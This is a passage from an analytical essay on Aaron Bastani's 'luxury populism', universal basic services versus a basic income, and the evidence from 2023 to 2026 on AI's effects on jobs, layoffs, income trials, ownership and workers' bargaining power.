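Bastani calls his political strategy "luxury populism". He rejects a revolutionary party on the Russian model and wants the left to win elections. He argues that most people have little time for politics and are most open to new ideas when they are about to vote. He wants the left to offer them abundance instead of sacrifice. He told Huck that his intended public was anyone who does not live off capital or rents, and that the short-term aim should be socialism or radical social democracy.

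Much of the programme begins locally. Public bodies would stop outsourcing and would buy what they still needed from nearby suppliers. The example is Preston, a city in northern England. John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor, coined the name "Preston model" at a press conference there, according to Thompson (2022). Bastani would go further and reserve some contracts for firms that met certain conditions, such as being a worker cooperative or based within ten kilometres. State-owned local and regional banks would lend to cooperatives and renewable energy projects. Central banks would put rising wages, high productivity and affordable housing ahead of low inflation.

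Workers would therefore own many local firms, the state would own the new banks, and universal services would bring much of the national economy into public ownership. Bastani does not want ministers to run everything. According to the review published by IEET, a technology think tank, he praises the economists Włodzimierz Brus and Kazimierz Łaski, who wanted publicly owned firms to operate independently of the government and of one another.

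Srnicek and Williams share Bastani's demand for full automation, but they propose a universal basic income, while he prefers free services. They also dismiss much local activism as "folk politics", whereas his plan starts with towns. Bastani says much more than they do about ownership.

### Services or cash

Bastani explained his preference in *The left should champion universal basic services, not UBI* (2023). A planned English trial would have paid 30 people £1,600 a month. Extending this to 38 million working-age adults would cost £730 billion a year, though he accepted that nobody was proposing that. A cheaper scheme, modelled by the pressure group Compass in 2016, would have paid working-age adults £244 a month and other groups less. It would have added more than £170 billion a year to public spending but reduced child poverty only from 16 to 10 per cent. He argued that the same money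 could give Britain free higher education, a national care service, free public transport, public broadband and abundant social housing.

The comparison is slightly unfair to a UBI, because a UBI moves money between households, while public services use up labour and materials. Under a UBI, many taxpayers would get back in cash much of what they paid in. Bastani also gave one total for his whole list without pricing each item.

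A team at University College London costed a smaller package. Open Labour's *A practical, socialist alternative to Universal Basic Income?* names the team as Henrietta Moore, Jonathan Portes, Andrew Percy and Howard Reed. The institute's summary, on the Citizen's Income Trust website, lists 1.5 million more social homes, free local transport and internet access, and a basic food programme. It puts the cost at an extra £20 a week from the top half of taxpayers.

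The economist in Quillette objects that UBS works like a UBI with every pound earmarked, whereas cash lets people choose, and that UBS needs large new bureaucracies. LSE's *The case for Universal Basic Services* suggests that governments could guarantee services through regulation, taxes and subsidies without providing all of them directly, which could avoid some of the bureaucracy. The loss of choice is harder to avoid, but public housing has an advantage over cash where homes are scarce, because private landlords can raise the rent when their tenants have more money.

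UBS would also do less than a full UBI to free people from jobs. If someone needs £400 a week and free services cover £250 of it, they still have to earn £150, so they can work fewer hours but cannot stop. A full UBI would let them refuse work altogether, as Srnicek and Williams wanted. Bastani may not see the two as rivals. According to Xenogothic's *AGI*, his 2019 interview with Novara Media included the idea that UBS could be a prerequisite for a UBI as well as an alternative to it.

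### Who would make it happen

Companies that profit from restricting access to abundant goods have no obvious reason to stop. Featherstone, in *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, thinks the book lacks a theory of power that would explain how these companies lose. Levy argues that the largest political changes of recent decades, such as the fall of the Soviet bloc, began with mass movements, not elections. Robinson doubts that cooperatives can spread very far, because they would have to compete with much bigger companies that could more easily afford the new machines.

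Bastani answers that a majority can change the law, and that towns can start without waiting for a national government. Connolly finds these first steps credible. But Labour lost the December 2019 general election heavily, six months after the book appeared. Towns could still change their purchasing, but new central bank targets and national services needed a government that Bastani's side no longer had any prospect of forming soon.

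Critics friendlier to markets ask whether such a government would do any good. The Quillette review calls Bastani's long transition socialism, which it says has failed in more than two dozen attempts. Lowrey (2019), in *Give Us Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, likes the vision but thinks Bastani gives capitalism too little credit for lifting billions out of poverty. The Soviet comparison fits only partly, since Bastani wants elections, independent firms and a role for markets. He also follows Marx in admiring capitalism's ability to innovate. But capitalist companies developed most of the technologies he describes, as UnHerd observes, so he needs a reason to expect that public firms and cooperatives would do as well.

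A more specific weakness of local procurement is that the gains can cancel out when every town adopts it. The Quillette reviewer asks why, if Preston gains by keeping its money in the city, the north of Preston should not stop trading with the south. A town with idle workers can gain by hiring them instead of outsiders. But suppose two towns each buy £10 million of goods from the other, and both switch to local suppliers. Each gains £10 million in orders and loses £10 million, and both may now pay more. Bastani wants the policy everywhere, so Preston's results are a poor guide to the policy's national effect. A preference for cooperatives could still change who owns local firms, but it risks patronage because politicians would have more say over who gets contracts and loans.

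### Technology and politics

Several critics on the left accuse Bastani of technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how society develops. Graham-Leigh notes that each of Bastani's disruptions begins with a new technology and that social change follows. Dale fears that people who think capitalism is already dissolving will see no need to organise against it.

Bastani anticipated the charge, writing that ideas, social relations and politics matter too. He gave the example of cultured meat, which companies developed partly because vegetarians and vegans wanted it. He also told Huck that the future he described was "not inevitable" and that people would have to fight for it politically. Levy replied that the book makes this qualification only in the last chapter, after long praise of the technologies. He wanted examples of power shaping technology, such as large electricity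 companies starving wind and solar power of funds.

Bastani's defence works for his policies, since a government can provide free buses without any theory of history, but it works less well for the communist part of his project. He told Huck that his short-term programme could pass for a version of twentieth-century social democracy. He calls the project communist because he expects technology to undermine wage labour and production for profit, and that expectation depends on extreme supply.

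## AI and jobs, 2023 to 2026: the programme meets the evidence

### The forecast for 2035

In 2015 Srnicek and Williams expected that, until about 2035, machines would remain poor at creative work, highly flexible work, work that involves emotion, and most work that relies on tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and struggle to write down. Their estimate was about ten years too late for much of the creative and flexible work that people do at a computer.

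Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite a software engineering benchmark on which AI systems scored 4.4 per cent in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024. By October 2026 AI models had also solved mathematical problems that human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including some well-known ones. Villarreal (2026), who recounts these results in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, observes that most came from applying known techniques where nobody had tried them. That may limit their originality, but much human creative work is done the same way.

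Jobs that depend on tacit knowledge have fared better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment has fallen in occupations built on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals. They also find that experienced workers' employment has grown faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge.

### Low unemployment, fewer first jobs

So far, these abilities have not caused mass unemployment. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.2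 per cent in June and had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers use Anthropic's model, Claude, to automate. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

McCrory works for a company that sells AI, but economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reach a similar result with a different measure. Their *What is really happening to jobs?* reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

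Both comparisons leave out graduates who have never had a job, because American statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation they last worked in. If AI mainly stops companies from hiring beginners, unemployment by occupation could miss much of the damage.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead use records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They rank occupations by how far a language model could take over the tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, and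 there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, it is smaller in national surveys, and the two groups had diverged at times before ChatGPT. SIEPR notes that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and that two studies date the fall in hiring to the months between then and ChatGPT's release. With further controls, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024. By then AI was capable enough to be a plausible cause, and the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

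Better evidence on cause comes from individual firms. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the timing of companies' procurement cycles, which was fixed in advance, to separate the effect of adopting AI from differences between adopters and other firms. Adopters shifted their demand from entry-level programmers to experienced staff. Beginners they turned away may have found work at smaller firms, so the result does not show that total employment fell. In a separate survey, reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), most firms expected AI to leave their entry-level hiring unchanged over the next two years, while 31.3 per cent expected it to reduce that hiring and 5.5 per cent expected it to increase it.

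The shift is surprising at first, because AI often helps beginners most. In one call centre that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent overall and by 30 per cent among novices. But such a tool can also let experienced workers do the routine work that novices would otherwise do.

By contrast, a large Danish study, also in SIEPR's review, found that AI had changed workers' daily tasks but not their employment, hours or earnings. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes claims of harm to particular groups as premature. Even so, the case that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations now looks fairly strong, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the gap AI explains.

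### Layoffs that name AI

The most quoted numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed employees find work and counts the job cuts employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 75,321 announced cuts for November 2026, 71 per cent more than in October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

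| Announced US job cuts, 2026 | Blamed on AI | Share of all cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May | 38,579 | about 40% |
| October | 1,265 | about 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

The series fell to 1,265 and then rose more than sixteenfold in a month, so it is a poor guide to a trend. A few large companies can move it, and some of their plans run for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. The November announcements did come from a wider range of industries. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that insurers and makers of consumer products now cite AI, as technology companies do.

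The count can also be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, and one that needs cash to buy AI equipment may cut staff whom no machine has replaced. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that these counts miss hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net 11,000 jobs a month. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even the November figure is just over 1 per cent of that number. Total announced cuts for the year were 41 per cent lower than in 2025.

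Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports the latest official figures. American employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent. One month of payroll data is too little to separate AI's effect on hiring from other causes.

Productivity growth is another check on the warnings of 2015. McCrory put American labour productivity growth at 2.0 per cent a year from early 2022 to early 2026, against 1.6 per cent before the pandemic. The gain of 0.4 points is well short of the fast growth that Benanav would expect from a wave of automation. Srnicek and Williams allowed for a lag that, for the technology of 2015, runs until 2030, so their explanation could still prove right. AI could also speed up productivity growth. Only a quarter of American workplaces used it by late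 2026, according to Goldman's tracker, so the employment figures come from an early stage of adoption.

Investment, which Srnicek and Williams wanted the state to subsidise, has moved much faster. Goldman expects companies to spend more than $1 trillion on AI worldwide in 2026. It also estimates that American construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than expected from the industry's normal trend, although that work ends when the buildings are finished. Private companies are therefore paying for much of the programme's first demand, full automation, and they will own the results.

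### A thousand dollars a month

The income demand has had a serious test. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and that the share in work or looking for it was about two percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's.

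An economist concerned with output would say that working less reduces the programme's value because people earn less, while a post-work writer would say it has the intended effect, because people are using a little security to take back some time. Recipients did not stop working, however, and in a smaller German trial, 122 people who received €1,200 a month for three years did not reduce their hours at all.

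Srnicek and Williams expected a UBI to let people refuse bad work and hold out for better, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' employment. The trial did not fully test the idea, because the payments were temporary and too small to live on, and 1,000 people scattered across two states cannot force employers to raise wages as a whole workforce might. The finding still counts against the hope that a modest payment alone would strengthen workers' bargaining position.

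Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost a gross $3.24 trillion. That is roughly a tenth of GDP, which Goldman's investment figures imply is about $33 trillion, and about three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. The net cost would be lower, as with any UBI. But $12,000 is below the official poverty line for a person living alone, which is close to $16,000, and raising the payment to that level would take the gross cost to about 13 per cent of GDP. A rich country could do this if voters accepted much higher taxes, but it would be harder than the fairly easy matter of taxes and savings that Srnicek and Williams described.

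### Who gets the gains

Some heads of AI companies are now asking for payments to everyone. Lichtenberg reports that by June 2026 Amodei was calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Elon Musk told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in November 2023 that AI would bring a "universal high income" and that people would work only if they wanted to. Musk has said little about who would pay for this income.

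Altman has been more specific. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he proposed taxing large American companies 2.5 per cent of their value each year, payable in shares. This and a similar tax on private land would fund an annual payment of cash and shares to every adult, which he thought could reach $13,500 within ten years. In 2024 he suggested giving everyone a portion of the computing power of a future AI model, to use, sell or donate.

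The share proposal is closer to collective ownership than it may seem. If companies issued the shares and a public fund kept them, the fund would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰) and more than half after twenty-eight. The public owner could then vote on what the companies built and how they treated their staff. But Altman wanted to give the shares to individuals. Those who needed money would tend to sell, and the shares would gradually return to people who could afford to keep them.

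Post-work writers want control over automation, which a payment alone does not provide. A household with $13,500 a year from privately owned AI has more money but no say over what the machines do, which jobs they replace, or whether higher productivity leads to more output or shorter hours. The free services that Bastani prefers to cash would put more of daily life under public control, but his scheme could also leave the AI companies private.

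Supporters of private ownership have a good economic argument that competition passes most of the benefit of new technology to customers through lower prices and better products. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value created by their innovations since the Second World War. If AI follows this pattern, the public will gain a great deal without owning anything, and a state that takes the AI companies' shares may discourage the investment that produces those gains. The argument is weaker if a handful of companies come to control the best models, and it assumes that people have wages to spend on the cheaper goods.

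Proposals on the left vary. An October 2025 report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots and seats for workers on company boards. The American policy writer Matt Bruenig has proposed a public fund that buys shares across the economy and pays everyone an equal dividend. The economist Pavlina Tcherneva argues for a job guarantee, in which the government funds a public job at a decent wage for anyone who wants one. This would let people refuse bad employers and would get useful work done, but it keeps the link between income and work that the post-work left wants to break.

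Others on the left reject the technology itself. Villarreal quotes an editorial from the autumn 2025 issue of the magazine *n+1*, subtitled "It's Ok to be a Luddite", which urged writers to refuse AI in creative work. It described language models as machines that recombine what they have consumed, and predicted that their improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". Evidence from the following year counted against this prediction. The editorial's other reason for refusal, that selling these systems as intelligent devalues human thought, does not depend on how good the systems become.

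Villarreal thinks such scepticism has warped the left's judgement. Writing in the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut* in October 2026, he agreed that AI was in a financial bubble but argued that the present technology leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines as broadly capable as people. He expects AGI by 2040 and thinks it will bring a new phase of class struggle. Like Srnicek and Williams, he wants the left to take the technology seriously instead of hoping it will fail. If he is right about AGI, though, their plan faces a serious difficulty.

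### Bargaining when nobody needs you

A UBI was supposed to strengthen workers because employers need them. In the earlier warehouse example, refusing the job could push up the wage because the machine cost £14 an hour, more than the £12 the job paid. If the machine cost £3 an hour, the employer would buy it whether or not anyone refused the job. The UBI would still protect people from poverty, but it would no longer give them any power over employers. Full automation, the programme's first demand, would extend this to most of the economy and so remove the leverage that the third demand, the UBI, was meant to create.

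Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions can gradually stop serving those interests, even if no machine rebels and no one plans it. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens who live on its payments. If it cut their UBI, they could not respond by striking.

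Pensioners are a counterexample, since they have no labour to withdraw, yet in most rich democracies they defend their incomes very successfully by voting. But governments in those countries still rely on workers, most of whom expect to become pensioners. It is uncertain whether votes would protect people as well if hardly anyone worked, because no democracy has ever been in that position.

Socialist critics of the 2015 programme can reply that ownership must change first. If the public already owns the machines when its labour stops mattering, its income comes from property and it does not have to bargain for a share. Williams has moved some way towards this view since 2015. Norway's experience gives it some support, because the country put its oil wealth into a public fund and remained a strong democracy, though it was one before it had the oil. However, public ownership protects people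 only while they control the government that manages it. Alaska also has a public oil fund, which pays every resident a yearly dividend, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half.

Changing ownership first would mean doing it while workers can still stop production. With American unemployment at 4 per cent, most of them still can, although young people who cannot get a first job do not have that power. The workers who have it do not necessarily want what the post-work left wants. In October 2024 dockers closed ports along the American east and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a pay rise of about 60 per cent over six years and, a few months later, limits on automation.
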